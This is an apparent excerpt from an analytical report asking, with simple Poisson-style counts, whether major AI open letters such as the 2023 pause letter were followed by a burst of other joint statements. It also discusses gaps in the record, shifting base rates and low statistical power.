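A simpler test is to count the statements in the month after a major call and compare that with the usual number. The dated record of AI statements from 29 March 2023 to 30 November 2026 contains 11 texts with at least ten signatories or authors:

- the pause letter, LAION's petition, and the letters from the AAAI leaders and the 12 members of the European Parliament
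- the extinction statement and the mostly British letter that opposed it
- the red lines call and the superintelligence statement
- "Pacing the Frontier", the paper by 22 researchers and the scientists' letter on containment.

Eleven texts appeared in 1,342 days, or about one every four months. At a constant rate, a 30-day window would contain about 0.25 texts (11 × 30 ÷ 1,342). The next table shows how many texts followed each major statement within 30 days. It includes Dario Amodei's essay as a major statement, although he was its only author.

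| Major statement | Expected | Actual | Which texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 0.25 | 3 | LAION, AAAI leaders, members of the European Parliament |
| Extinction statement | 0.25 | 0 | |
| Red lines call | 0.25 | 1 | Superintelligence statement |
| Superintelligence statement | 0.25 | 0 | |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | 0.25 | 0 | |
| Amodei's essay | 0.25 | 1 | Paper by 22 researchers |
| Total | 1.5 | 5 | |

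Three texts appeared in the month after the pause letter, far more than expected. If texts appeared independently at a constant rate, about one 30-day window in 500 would contain three or more. In the 30-day windows after the other statements, two texts appeared in total, compared with an expected 1.2, and both had probably been in preparation before the statement they followed.

But one in 500 is much too low. Most of the 11 texts are in the record because somebody was looking for responses to a famous statement, and nobody searched the quiet months as carefully. The record leaves out at least seven other joint letters or declarations on AI, among them the Future of Life Institute's letter with The Elders in February 2024 and the open-weights letter of July 2026. Adding those seven raises the expected number to 0.4 and the chance of three or more to about one in 120. If a full search found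 49 texts, only slightly more than one a month, the chance would be one in ten. That many texts seems quite possible for a subject as busy as AI.

The constant rate is also unrealistic. GPT-4 had just come out when the pause letter appeared, so people had other reasons to write about AI that spring. Six of the 11 texts came out in the 112 days up to 19 July 2023, a rate of 1.6 per 30 days. At that rate, a 30-day window would contain three or more texts 22 per cent of the time. This figure overstates the probability of a chance cluster, because the rate includes the cluster itself. Still, we can't tell from the count whether people were responding to the pause letter or to GPT-4. Of the three texts, only the one by the members of the European Parliament was clearly a direct reply to the letter.

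The result for "Pacing the Frontier" depends on the counting rule. The record contains no text with ten or more signatories in the following 30 days, which would happen 78 per cent of the time at the constant rate. But on the thirtieth day, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported on a joint letter about defending against AI-assisted hacking. The letter called on organisations to fix their worst security weaknesses, and on AI companies to give defenders access to their most capable models during major attacks. The record excludes it because it did not ask anyone to slow AI down. A slightly looser definition would raise the count from zero to one, which would move it from well below the expected number to well above it.

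With so few statements, researchers could detect only a very large effect. If a major call doubled the number of joint statements in the next 30 days, from 0.25 to 0.5, they would need about 35 major calls to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, and the record has six.
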